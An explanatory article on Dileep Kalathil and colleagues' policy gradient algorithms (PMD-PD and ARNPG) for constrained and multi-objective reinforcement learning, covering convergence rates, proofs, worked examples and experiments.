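# Dileep Kalathil on policy gradient methods for constrained and multi-objective reinforcement learning

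## What problem do these algorithms solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep some other quantity, such as its distance from obstacles or the charge in a battery, at an acceptable level. Policy gradient methods are a widely used family of algorithms for both versions. They improve behaviour in many small steps, and it was unclear how few steps could be enough for the constrained version.

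Dileep Kalathil, an electrical engineer at Texas A&M University, worked on these algorithms with four colleagues there: Tao Liu, Ruida Zhou, P. R. Kumar and Chao Tian. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents PMD-PD, an algorithm for problems with constraints. A second paper by the same five, *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, covers problems with several objectives at once. The dblp publication list *Dileep M. Kalathil* shows the first paper only as a preprint and the second at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

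The safety problems Kalathil describes arise in physical systems. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, slides for a US National Science Foundation meeting, Kalathil (2021) lists collisions, falls and blackouts as outcomes a controller must avoid, and notes that standard algorithms typically maximise a single objective. Texas A&M Engineering's *Kalathil addresses reinforcement learning challenges* gives the example of a power system whose voltage variations must be kept under control.

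### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of repeated choice. It has states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

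R(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a second signal g(s,a), for instance a safety score, with its own value G(π) computed in the same way. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to G(π) ≥ b

Here b is a threshold that the designer sets. With several constraints, each has its own signal and threshold. The shortfall is b − G(π), which is positive when the policy breaks the constraint. The optimality gap is the best reward value achievable under the constraints minus the value the policy achieves. (Liu and colleagues mostly write the problem with costs to minimise, which only flips the signs.)

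For example, suppose a machine makes one choice and then stops, so γ = 0. The risky action has reward 1 and safety score 0, and the safe action has reward 0 and safety score 0.8. Expected safety must be at least 0.6. If the machine takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is p and its expected safety is 0.8(1 − p). The constraint 0.8(1 − p) ≥ 0.6 gives p ≤ 0.25, so the best policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 0.25.

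Neither fixed choice does as well, because always acting safely earns no reward and always taking the risk breaks the constraint. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a CMDP typically needs a random mixture, since the constraint's threshold usually falls between the safety levels that deterministic policies reach and only a mixture can meet it exactly. Liu and colleagues add that the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most methods for ordinary MDPs, may also fail in CMDPs.

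### How a policy gradient step works

A policy gradient method represents the policy with adjustable parameters θ and moves them in the direction that increases the value fastest. Small problems commonly use the tabular softmax policy, which has one parameter for each state-action pair and sets π(a|s) proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). The natural policy gradient (NPG) multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in θ alters the action probabilities.

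For tabular softmax policies the result is simple. As Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show, one NPG step with step size η amounts to

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( η A(s,a) / (1 − γ) )

The advantage A(s,a) is the gain from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely relative to those with a negative one. In the illustration, every NPG step on reward alone makes the risky action more likely, so the update must also account for the constraint.

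### Non-convex in one description, linear in another

The value need not be a concave function of the policy, so the standard guarantees for hill-climbing do not apply. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 only after two correct moves in a row, and makes each correct move with probability q. Ignoring discounting, its value is q². This is 0 at q = 0 and 1 at q = 1, but only 0.25 at q = 0.5, where a concave function would be at least 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the value need not be concave in softmax parameters either. In 2020 Ding, Zhang and colleagues showed, in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, that constraints add a second difficulty, because the set of parameters that satisfy a constraint need not be convex.

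A change of variables removes the difficulty. The visitation distribution d(s,a) of a policy is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ P(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ² P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ]

Every value is linear in d, because R is the sum of d(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and G is the same with g in place of r. The possible visitation distributions form a convex set, because they are the probability distributions that satisfy a set of linear balance equations, which match the time spent in each state to the flow into it. In the two-move example, averaging the visitation distributions of the q = 0 and q = 1 policies gives the distribution of a policy that makes the first move correctly half the time and always makes the second move correctly. That policy earns 0.5, the average of the two original policies'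 values.

In these variables, a CMDP is a linear programme. Liu and colleagues give two reasons not to solve it directly: doing so takes a lot of computation when there are many states and actions, and it requires the transition probabilities, which an algorithm that learns from experience does not have. They instead use the linear programme to show that strong duality holds for the original problem.

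### The multiplier

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π,λ) = R(π) + λ ( G(π) − b )

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much weight safety gets relative to reward. For any fixed λ, maximising L means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r + λg, so unconstrained methods apply. The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L over all policies at a given λ. Strong duality means the minimum of D over λ ≥ 0 equals the best reward value achievable under the constraint.

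In the illustration, L = p + λ(0.8(1 − p) − 0.6). The risky action contributes 1 to the combined reward and the safe action contributes 0.8λ. Below λ = 1.25 the best response is always to take the risk, and above it always to play safe, which gives

D(λ) = max( 1 − 0.6λ, 0.2λ )

D reaches its minimum of 0.25, the same reward as before, at λ = 1.25. At this λ, both actions give the same value of the Lagrangian, so every p maximises it, including values of p that violate the constraint. Finding the right multiplier therefore does not by itself produce the right policy.

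Proofs in this area usually also assume Slater's condition, which says that some policy meets every constraint with a margin ξ > 0, so that G(π) ≥ b + ξ. The margin keeps the multiplier from growing without limit. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the optimal λ by the reward that the strictly safe policy gives up, divided by ξ. In the illustration, always playing safe has margin 0.2 and gives up 0.25, so the bound is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, which equals the optimal λ in this case. Ding and colleagues call the condition mild, since designers usually know some policy that is safer than necessary. It fails if the designer sets the threshold at the highest attainable level. With b = 0.8 in the illustration, only the always-safe policy qualifies, with no margin, and every λ from 1.25 upwards is optimal.

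### Two earlier algorithms

NPG-PD, the 2020 method of Ding and colleagues, is a primal-dual method that updates the policy and the multiplier λ together. Each iteration takes one NPG step on the combined reward r + λg and changes λ by a small multiple of the current shortfall, so λ rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy more than satisfies it. The method also keeps λ within a fixed interval, and computing the upper end, 2/((1 − γ)ξ), requires knowing the margin ξ.

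When this method starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0 in the illustration, the safety shortfall carries no penalty, so the probability of the risky action, p, rises. The shortfall pushes λ up, and p starts to fall once λ passes 1.25. But λ keeps rising until p has dropped to 0.25, and by then λ is well above 1.25. So p keeps falling, making the policy safer than it needs to be, until λ has come back down to 1.25.

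Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) object to this delay in *CRPO*, and their algorithm uses no multipliers. At each iteration, CRPO estimates the constrained values and checks them against the thresholds, with a small tolerance. If every constraint holds, it takes a policy step that improves reward. Otherwise, it picks a violated constraint and takes a step toward satisfying it. In the illustration, CRPO first cuts p until safety is close enough to 0.6, then alternates between the two kinds of step. It returns a policy drawn at random from those at which it took a reward step. Xu and colleagues also see a practical advantage in having no multipliers, because primal-dual methods can be sensitive to the starting multiplier and the step size.

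Both algorithms came with the same guarantee for tabular softmax policies. After T iterations, the optimality gap and the constraint violation are at most of order 1/√T. For NPG-PD the guarantee assumes exact gradients (the values of each policy are known without sampling error) and concerns averages over all the policies produced in training. With exact gradients and no constraints, NPG does much better: Agarwal and colleagues proved a rate of 1/T, with at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to bring the gap below ε, however many states and actions there are. The difference is large in practice. Cutting a 1/T error bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many steps, while a 1/√T bound takes a hundred times as many. (*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) has since improved the unconstrained result to linear convergence, meaning an error that shrinks geometrically.)

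### Why 1/√T looked like a limit

The obstacle seemed to be the shape of the dual function D. For each fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ. D is the upper envelope of these lines, and the finitely many deterministic policies are enough to trace it, so D is piecewise linear with kinks. In the illustration, D is a V with its corner at λ = 1.25 and slopes of −0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right.

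Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the slope approaches zero, so gradient steps shrink. On the V, the slope stays equally steep right up to the corner, so a method with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across it, with an error proportional to the step. Smaller steps reduce that error but take longer to reach the corner. The best compromise over T iterations is a step of order 1/√T, which leaves an error of the same order. NPG-PD uses a step of this order for its multiplier. Liu and colleagues remark that a faster rate therefore seems impossible for gradient-based primal-dual methods, even with direct access to the best policy for every λ.

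For the general limit they cite Sébastien Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014). Under the theorem there, any method whose moves combine the slopes it has seen so far has an error above a constant times 1/√t after t steps on some convex function with bounded slope, provided t does not exceed the dimension of the problem. The dual function has one dimension per constraint, so with a single constraint the theorem covers only one step and does not rule out a faster method after that. With one multiplier, bisection would work, since the sign of the slope shows on which side of λ the minimum lies. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) later used a more general version of this idea, a cutting-plane method that repeatedly discards part of the space of multipliers. CMDPs therefore allow rates faster than 1/√T, which was a barrier for one way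 of updating the multipliers.

Gradient-type methods may also have a way around it. Chewi (2026) explains in *Lectures on Optimization* that non-smooth problems can be solved at the rates for smooth problems when the non-smooth part permits a proximal step, which minimises the function plus a penalty for moving away from the current point. Liu and colleagues cite a related result in constrained convex optimisation, where Yu and Neely reached a rate of 1/T by combining a proximal step with modified multipliers. But that result relies on convexity, and a CMDP is not convex in its policy parameters. Liu and colleagues asked whether a policy gradient algorithm for CMDPs could provably converge to the global optimum faster than 1/√T.

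## How did the 2021 algorithm reach a faster rate for constrained problems?

PMD-PD (policy mirror descent-primal dual) is a primal-dual method like NPG-PD, but it changes both the policy update and the multiplier update. The policy update uses the current constraint shortfall as well as the multiplier, and it penalizes large changes from the previous policy. With exact gradients, these changes reduce the average optimality gap and constraint violation to order log(T)/T after T policy updates.

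### One macro step

The algorithm runs in outer rounds called macro steps, and each macro step contains several policy updates called inner steps. Macro step k starts with a policy π_k, a multiplier λ and a shortfall s = b − G(π_k). It first fixes the weight on safety:

w = λ + η′s

Here η′ is the step size for the multiplier. An ordinary primal-dual method uses λ alone. The last multiplier update already added η′s to λ, so adding it again normally gives the value λ would reach next if the shortfall stayed the same. The weight therefore rises sooner when the policy breaks the constraint and falls sooner when it is safer than it needs to be.

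The inner steps then look for the policy that maximises

R(π) + w G(π) − (α / (1 − γ)) · D(π‖π_k)

D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the action probabilities of π and π_k, averaged over the states that π visits. The KL weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and π_k is the anchor policy. One NPG step usually cannot solve this problem, because the worth of an action depends on what the policy does later. With the step size that Liu and colleagues prescribe, each inner step sets

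new π(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a) / α )

where Q(s,a) is the worth of taking action a in state s and then following the current inner policy, counting reward, weighted safety and future KL penalties. The error shrinks by a factor of γ per inner step, so the number of inner steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

Finally, the algorithm measures the new policy's shortfall s′ and updates the multiplier:

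new λ = max( −η′s′, λ + η′s′ )

The usual rule has 0 in place of −η′s′. The difference matters when the policy is safer than required. Suppose λ = 0, η′ = 1 and s′ = −0.3. The usual rule would leave λ at 0, and the next weight would be 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, which would reward the policy for being unsafe. The new rule sets λ to 0.3 and the weight to 0. Unlike NPG-PD, PMD-PD puts no cap on λ and does not require the value of the Slater margin ξ, because Liu and colleagues prove that λ stays bounded without a cap.

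### Why the anchor has to move

A more common way to make policy optimisation better behaved is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly. A bonus with a fixed weight changes which policy is best. In the two-action machine from the previous section, without its constraint, the risky action earns 1 and the safe action earns 0. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.73 instead of 1, and further training does not change that.

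With a KL weight of 1 and a uniform starting policy, PMD-PD also reaches a probability of 0.73 after one macro step, since a KL penalty towards the uniform policy is the same as an entropy bonus up to a constant. PMD-PD then measures the penalty from the new policy instead of the uniform one. The next two macro steps raise the probability to 0.88 and 0.95, and it keeps approaching 1. The penalty is zero when the policy stays the same, so it does not pull the policy away once it is optimal.

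### The update on the two-action example

Now put the constraint back, so that the optimum takes the risky action with probability p = 0.25. The shortfall is 0.8p − 0.2. With γ = 0 there are no later choices, so a single inner step solves the penalised problem exactly. For α = 1 and η′ = 1, each macro step adds 1 − 0.8(λ + s) to the log-odds of the risky action, log(p/(1 − p)). Starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0, the run goes as follows:

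| Macro steps completed | p | Shortfall s | λ | Weight λ + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| 12 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 22 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.36 |

The violation grows for three macro steps because p rises while the weight is below 1.25. The policy first meets the constraint after eight steps, then satisfies it by far more than necessary, and then breaks it again by a smaller amount. PMD-PD therefore reduces the overshooting of NPG-PD but does not remove it. Without the extra η′s in the weight, the first peak would be about 0.88 instead of 0.79.

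The effect also appears near the optimum, where a linear approximation describes how small errors in the log-odds and λ change with each macro step. Without the extra term, the approximation's matrix has determinant 1 and complex eigenvalues, so the errors circle the optimum without shrinking. With the term, the determinant is 0.88, and the errors shrink by about 6% per macro step. These figures come from a calculation for one small example, not from a theorem in the paper.

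### The guarantee

The main theorem covers tabular softmax policies with exact gradients, m constraints and |A| actions. It allows any η′ above 0 and up to 1, and sets α = 2γ²mη′/(1 − γ)³. After K macro steps,

average optimality gap ≤ (1/K) · [ α log|A| / (1 − γ) + 1 + 2 / (3(1 − γ)) ]

The average violation of each constraint is also at most a constant divided by K. That constant grows with the size of the optimal multipliers λ*, so it can be large when the Slater margin is small. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

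Each macro step needs a number of inner steps of order log(K)/(1 − γ). In terms of the total number T of policy updates, the bounds become, up to constant factors,

average gap: m log|A| · log(C\*T) / ((1 − γ)⁵ T)

average violation: ‖λ\*‖ √(m log|A|) · log(C\*T) / ((1 − γ)³ T)

where C\* does not depend on T. The powers of 1 − γ are steep. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first bound by 100,000, leaving aside the logarithm.

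The formula for α contains a slip. When γ = 0, as in the two-action example, it gives α = 0, which would mean no penalty. The slip arises because Liu and colleagues bound the change in the visitation distribution by γ/(1 − γ) times the change in the policy. This bound omits the immediate change in action probabilities, so it fails for small γ. Replacing the γ in the numerator with 1 repairs the proof, with α = 2mη′/(1 − γ)³. The constants get somewhat larger, but the rate stays the same.

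### Where the faster rate comes from

The proof shows that the gap in each macro step is at most the sum of a few terms that depend on how the policy and the multiplier changed. If a term has the form "quantity before the step minus quantity after it", summing over K steps cancels everything except the first and last values. The total stays bounded however large K is, so dividing by K gives a rate of 1/K.

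With an ordinary multiplier update, the change in λ² accounts for the product λs′ except for an error of order η′s′² at each step, which does not cancel. These errors add up over K steps, so even the best choice of η′ gives only the usual 1/√K rate.

The extra term in the policy weight contributes η′ss′, which equals

(η′/2) · [ s² + s′² − (s − s′)² ]

Together with the leftover error, −η′s′² under the new multiplier rule, this becomes

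(η′/2) · (s² − s′²) − (η′/2) · (s − s′)²

The first part now cancels over successive steps. The second part depends only on how much the shortfall changed, which is small if the policy changed little. The KL penalty offsets this second part if α is large enough, and that condition gives the formula for α.

This technique comes from convex optimisation. Yu and Neely (2015), in *A Simple Parallel Algorithm with an O(1/t) Convergence Rate*, introduced the modified maximum and the extra weight from the previous step, and added a penalty on the squared distance from the previous point. They explain that the penalty alone could not cancel the main error terms, but it cancels what remains once the extra weight is in place. Their method requires convexity but not strong convexity, so it also covers linear objectives. It therefore suits CMDPs, where every value is linear in the visitation distribution.

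Liu and colleagues had to show that the argument still holds when the algorithm works with policies, since the problem is not convex in the policy. They prove that the averaged KL penalty is a Bregman divergence between visitation distributions. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent; squared distance is another example. So the problem inside each macro step is convex in the visitation distribution, even though the algorithm solves it with NPG steps on the policy.

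For such problems, a standard inequality says that the new policy falls short of the optimal policy π\* by at most a multiple of D(π\*‖π_k) − D(π\*‖π_{k+1}), plus a small error from stopping the inner steps early. These differences also cancel when summed over iterations, leaving at most the first divergence, D(π\*‖π_0). Since training starts from the uniform policy, this is at most log|A|, which explains the logarithm in the theorem.

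The 1/√T barrier came from the kink in the dual function, where the best response to λ changes abruptly. PMD-PD never computes this best response. Its KL penalty makes the policy change gradually, so the shortfall does too. Liu and colleagues remark that just taking more gradient steps on the ordinary Lagrangian does not appear to give a faster rate.

### The bound in numbers

Take γ = 0.8, ten actions, one constraint and η′ = 1. The theorem's formula gives a KL weight of 160 and an average gap of at most about 1,846/K. Bringing this below 0.1, when values can be as high as 5, takes about 18,500 macro steps. Each of them needs at least 74 inner steps, which makes about 1.4 million policy updates. (The repaired formula gives a KL weight of 250 and a bound of about 2,883/K.)

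A smaller η′ balances the two bounds better. With η′ = 0.01, the KL weight falls to 1.6 and the gap bound falls to about 23/K. If the optimal multiplier λ\* is 1, the violation bound rises from about 62/K to 221/K, so about 2,200 macro steps are enough to bring both bounds below 0.1. But the best η′ depends on λ\*, which is unknown at the start.

Liu and colleagues compared PMD-PD with two baselines, NPG-PD and CRPO, on one randomly generated CMDP with 20 states, ten actions, γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 3. They ran the baselines with code shared by the baselines' designers. On a plot with logarithmic axes, an error that shrinks like 1/T has a slope of −1, and one that shrinks like 1/√T has a slope of −0.5. For PMD-PD, the slopes of both the average gap and the average violation were between −0.9 and −1. For both baselines, the slope of the gap was about −0.5. CRPO met the constraint quickly,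 but its reward improved more slowly.

These slopes match the theory well, but the experiment did not use the theorem's settings. PMD-PD took one inner step per macro step, while the theorem requires dozens. Its policy step size was 1, which is 800 times the 0.00125 that the theorem prescribes for the experiment's η′ = 1. So the results suggest that a simpler and much more aggressive version than the one the proof covers can work, at least on this problem.

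### Two other routes to the same rate

Two other groups reached similar rates in 2021 by smoothing the dual function with an entropy bonus. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, prove that the bonus makes the function smooth enough for accelerated gradient steps on the multipliers. Their result requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency, which holds if the starting distribution covers all states.

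Ying and colleagues' rate is Õ(1/T), but only for the problem that includes the bonus. With a bonus of weight τ, the solution can be worse than the true optimum by up to τ log|A|/(1 − γ). Reducing τ to remove this bias makes the dual function less smooth, and the rate for the original problem falls back to Õ(1/√T). With a single constraint, though, they can search for the multiplier by bisection, which reaches accuracy ε in the original problem in about log²(1/ε) iterations. This is much faster than PMD-PD, but PMD-PD handles several constraints and does not assume that the policies visit every state.

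Li, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, reach a complexity of Õ(1/ε) for the original problem, or a rate of Õ(1/T). Their algorithm, AR-CPO, uses an entropy bonus, a quadratic penalty on the multipliers and accelerated multiplier updates, and it averages the visitation distributions of the policies it produces. Its bound also depends less strongly on the discount factor, scaling as (1 − γ)^−3.5, compared with (1 − γ)^−5 for PMD-PD's gap.

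In exchange, AR-CPO caps the multipliers at a level that depends on ξ. It also assumes uniform ergodicity, meaning that the influence of the starting state decays at a geometric rate under the policies in question. Li and colleagues note that they first submitted their paper in January 2021, so PMD-PD was not the only method to improve on the 1/√T rate. PMD-PD's contribution is to do so without an entropy bonus, a known margin or an assumption about which states the policies reach.

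### When values must be estimated

In most applications the exact value of a policy is unknown, so Liu and colleagues also give a version of PMD-PD that estimates it from sampled trajectories. With high probability, this version brings the average gap and violation to order ε with Õ(1/ε³) samples, while CRPO's bound was of order 1/ε⁴. The sampled PMD-PD uses about 1/ε macro steps, a logarithmic number of inner steps in each, and about 1/ε² trajectories per estimate. On the same 20-state problem, it improved reward faster than the sampled baselines, and all three algorithms soon met the constraint.

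The result assumes a generative model, which is a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. The inner steps require fresh trajectories from every state-action pair. That is reasonable for a small simulated problem, but a physical robot cannot be placed in every possible state on demand.

*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, NeurIPS 2024) later improved on 1/ε³, proving a bound of Õ((1 − γ)^−7 ε^−2) for policies with general parameters, such as neural networks. Its algorithm, PD-ANPG, uses momentum to estimate the NPG direction more efficiently. An additional error remains if the policy class is not rich enough. The proof also requires the Fisher information matrix to stay safely invertible. Tabular softmax policies fail this condition because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves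 the policy unchanged, so the result does not directly replace the one for PMD-PD.

Mondal and Aggarwal compare their result with a lower bound of order (1 − γ)^−5 ε^−2. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, 2022) shows that this bound is for algorithms that must satisfy the constraint exactly. If small violations are acceptable, as they are for PMD-PD and PD-ANPG, a method that first builds a model of the transitions needs only Õ(SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)) samples for S states and A actions, which matches the best possible rate without constraints. Exact satisfaction takes Õ(SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²)) samples, so it requires many more when the margin ξ is small.

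*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) addresses large state spaces where a d-dimensional linear model describes the rewards and transitions. It obtains a sample complexity of Õ(d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)) with small constraint violations, and this bound does not depend on the number of states.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the need for a generative model in small problems. Its algorithm learns from ordinary episodes of H steps, and needs Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes if small constraint violations are allowed or Õ(SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²)) if none are. Both figures match the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

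## How does the anchor-changing method handle several objectives?

Constraints are one way to settle a conflict between objectives, but they don't suit every problem. A network operator, for instance, may want to share capacity fairly among users instead of maximising one user's throughput and setting minimums for the rest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) present a framework for such problems, ARNPG, in *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps the inner loop of PMD-PD but lets the designer change the rule that sets its reward.

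### Three criteria, three policies

With m objectives, each policy π has a value vector V(π) = (V₁(π), …, V_m(π)). The simplest way to compare two vectors is to take a weighted sum of each one's entries, using fixed weights. Maximising this sum rarely produces a compromise between the objectives. In the two-action machine, almost any choice of weights favours a single action, as with a fixed multiplier.

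Zhou and colleagues consider three criteria that can favour a mixture. The first is to satisfy the hard constraints of a CMDP. The second, proportional fairness, is met by a value vector from which no change of policy gives a positive sum of percentage changes. With equal weights, this means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the values. The third, the max-min criterion, is to maximise the smallest value after dividing each value by a scale the designer sets.

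In the two-action machine, with reward value p and safety value 0.8(1 − p), the criteria choose different policies:

| Criterion | p | Reward value | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of at least 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Max-min | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

Moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the reward value by 20% and lowers the safety value by 20%, which does not improve the proportional fairness objective. Max-min chooses the p that makes the two values equal, so its choice depends on their units. If the designer first divides safety by its maximum of 0.8, max-min chooses p = 0.5, as proportional fairness does in any units. Neither criterion reaches a safety value of 0.6 here, so neither can replace a constraint when safety has a required minimum.

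### Turning a direction into a reward

In ordinary convex optimisation, an algorithm could move the value vector itself. Mirror ascent, a standard method, picks the next point by maximising progress in some direction minus a penalty for moving far from the current point. A learning algorithm cannot pick a value vector directly, because it controls only the policy. Each macro step of ARNPG therefore works as follows:

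1. Choose a direction of improvement G_k, with one number for each objective.
2. Combine the m rewards into one, r̃_k(s,a) = G_k,₁ r₁(s,a) + … + G_k,m r_m(s,a).
3. Starting from the anchor policy π_k, take t_k NPG steps to increase the value of r̃_k minus (α/(1 − γ)) · D(π‖π_k), where D is the averaged KL divergence from before.
4. Make the resulting policy the new anchor, π_{k+1}.

Values are linear in rewards, so the value of r̃_k is the sum of the objectives' values weighted by G_k. Improving the policy on r̃_k therefore moves its value vector in the chosen direction. Only the first of the four steps depends on the criterion.

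### Why rates carry over from convex optimisation

The main technical result, Proposition 1, concerns tabular softmax policies. Let W_k(π) be the value of r̃_k under π. If the inner loop uses the step size (1 − γ)/α and runs for at least

t_k = (1/(1 − γ)) · log( 5 max|r̃_k| / ((1 − γ)² ε_k) ) + 1

steps, then for every policy π,

W_k(π_{k+1}) − (α/(1 − γ)) D(π_{k+1}‖π_k) ≥ W_k(π) − (α/(1 − γ)) D(π‖π_k) + (α/(1 − γ)) D(π‖π_{k+1}) − ε_k

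Without the term D(π‖π_{k+1}), this would mean only that the new policy is within ε_k of the best penalised value. The extra term means that any other policy does worse, by an amount that grows with its distance from the new one.

In the earlier run of the two-action machine on reward alone, with α = 1 and a uniform starting policy, the risky action has probability 0.731 after the first macro step. This new policy has a penalised value of 0.620. Always taking the risk, the true optimum, has a penalised value of 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. The difference, 0.313, is exactly the KL divergence of the always-risky policy from the new one.

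The optimum's divergence from the current policy has therefore fallen by 0.380 in one macro step, from 0.693 to 0.313. By the proposition, this fall is at least as large as the new policy's optimality gap, which is 0.269. As in the PMD-PD proof, the falls over a whole run add up to at most the starting divergence, so the average gap over K macro steps is at most 0.693/K.

Mirror ascent satisfies the same inequality in convex problems, and convergence proofs for many methods rely on that inequality. Proposition 1 lets Zhou and colleagues follow those proofs for policies. As with PMD-PD, the inner loop adds only a logarithmic factor to the rate. For example, at γ = 0.8, halving the error ε_k takes about 3.5 more inner steps.

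### Smooth criteria

Proportional fairness is one of a class of criteria in which the designer maximises a concave, β-smooth function F of the value vector. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the change in the values. For this class, the algorithm ARNPG-IMD (implicit mirror descent) uses the gradient of F at the current values as its direction.

With the sum of logarithms, each objective's weight is 1 divided by its current value, so an objective counts for more when its value is low. At p = 0.8 in the two-action machine, reward has weight 1/0.8 = 1.25 and safety has weight 1/0.16 = 6.25. The safe action is then worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and the risky one 1.25, so p falls. At p = 0.5, both actions are worth 2 and the policy does not change.

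For α ≥ β/(1 − γ)³, the theorem bounds the optimality gap after K macro steps, measured in F, by

2α log|A| / ((1 − γ)K)

The bound is of order β log(T)/((1 − γ)⁵T), where T is the total number of policy updates. It holds for the average over training and therefore also for the best policy found, which the algorithm returns.

The logarithm is not smooth near zero, so Zhou and colleagues replace log Vᵢ with log(δ + Vᵢ) for a small constant δ. The smoothness constant β then grows like 1/δ² as δ shrinks. With two equally weighted objectives, ten actions, γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, β is 20,000 and the bound is about 58 million divided by K. The 1/K rate is fast, but with these settings the bound is too large to be of much use for a run of realistic length.

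### Constraints, and the earlier preprint

For CMDPs, the algorithm is ARNPG-EPD (extra primal-dual). Its weights, multiplier update and KL penalty are the same as PMD-PD's, so the two are essentially the same algorithm and have the same Õ(1/T) rate.

The theorem requires a KL weight α ≥ 2mη′/(1 − γ)³, where m now counts the reward as well as the constraints. In the numerical case from the previous section, with η′ = 1, this gives α = 500 and a gap of at most about 17,300/K, compared with 1,846/K in the 2021 theorem. The lemma that bounds changes in the visitation distribution still contains the slip described earlier, but the larger α is enough for the theorem to hold once the lemma is corrected.

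This primal-dual update appears in a 2021 preprint by Liu and colleagues, the same five people who wrote the 2022 paper. In the 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the update is new to the CMDP literature, and they do not cite the preprint. In Appendix F, on related work, they name the algorithms of Ying and colleagues and of Li and colleagues as two concurrent works with similar rates, but leave out PMD-PD.

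The most likely explanation is that the conference paper includes the preprint's main result, which would fit with dblp listing the preprint only on arXiv. Either way, the two constrained theorems are versions of the same result, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

### The max-min criterion

The smallest of several values has a kink wherever the worst-off objective changes, so ARNPG-IMD does not apply. Following the slope on either side of the kink guarantees only a rate of 1/√T. Zhou and colleagues instead use the fact that the minimum equals the lowest weighted average:

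min( V₁, …, V_m ) = min over λ of ( λ₁V₁ + … + λ_mV_m )

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. The weighted average is smooth in both the policy and λ. The policy tries to raise it, while λ shifts weight towards the objective that is doing worst.

If both sides respond only to each other's current position, they can circle the solution. ARNPG-OMDA (optimistic mirror descent ascent) avoids this by updating twice from the same anchor, (π_k, λ_k). The first update moves to a provisional pair, using the directions measured at the previous provisional pair. The second is the actual step, which starts again from the anchor and uses the directions measured at the new provisional pair.

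The two-action machine shows the difference. Take α = 1 and a step size of η′ = 1 for λ, and consider small errors around the solution p = 0.444. With simultaneous updates from the current pair, the errors grow by about 9% per macro step. With the two-stage update, they shrink by about 15%. (These figures come from a linear approximation for this example, with larger steps than the theorem allows.)

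The theorem requires η′ ≤ 1/(6β) and α ≥ 6β/(1 − γ)³, where β measures the smoothness of the weighted average. The optimality gap is then at most

3α log|A| / ((1 − γ)K) + log(m) / (η′K)

The convergence rate is again Õ(1/T), where T is the number of policy updates. It applies to the smallest entry of the value vector after it is averaged over training, so an individual policy from the run can do worse.

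### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested the fairness and max-min algorithms on a random problem built like the 20-state one from the constrained tests. With exact gradients, the gap of ARNPG-IMD fell at a slope of about −1 on logarithmic axes, as the theorem predicts. For max-min, they compared ARNPG-OMDA with a baseline that takes each NPG step on whichever objective is currently worst. After they tuned both methods, ARNPG-OMDA converged faster, again with a slope of about −1.

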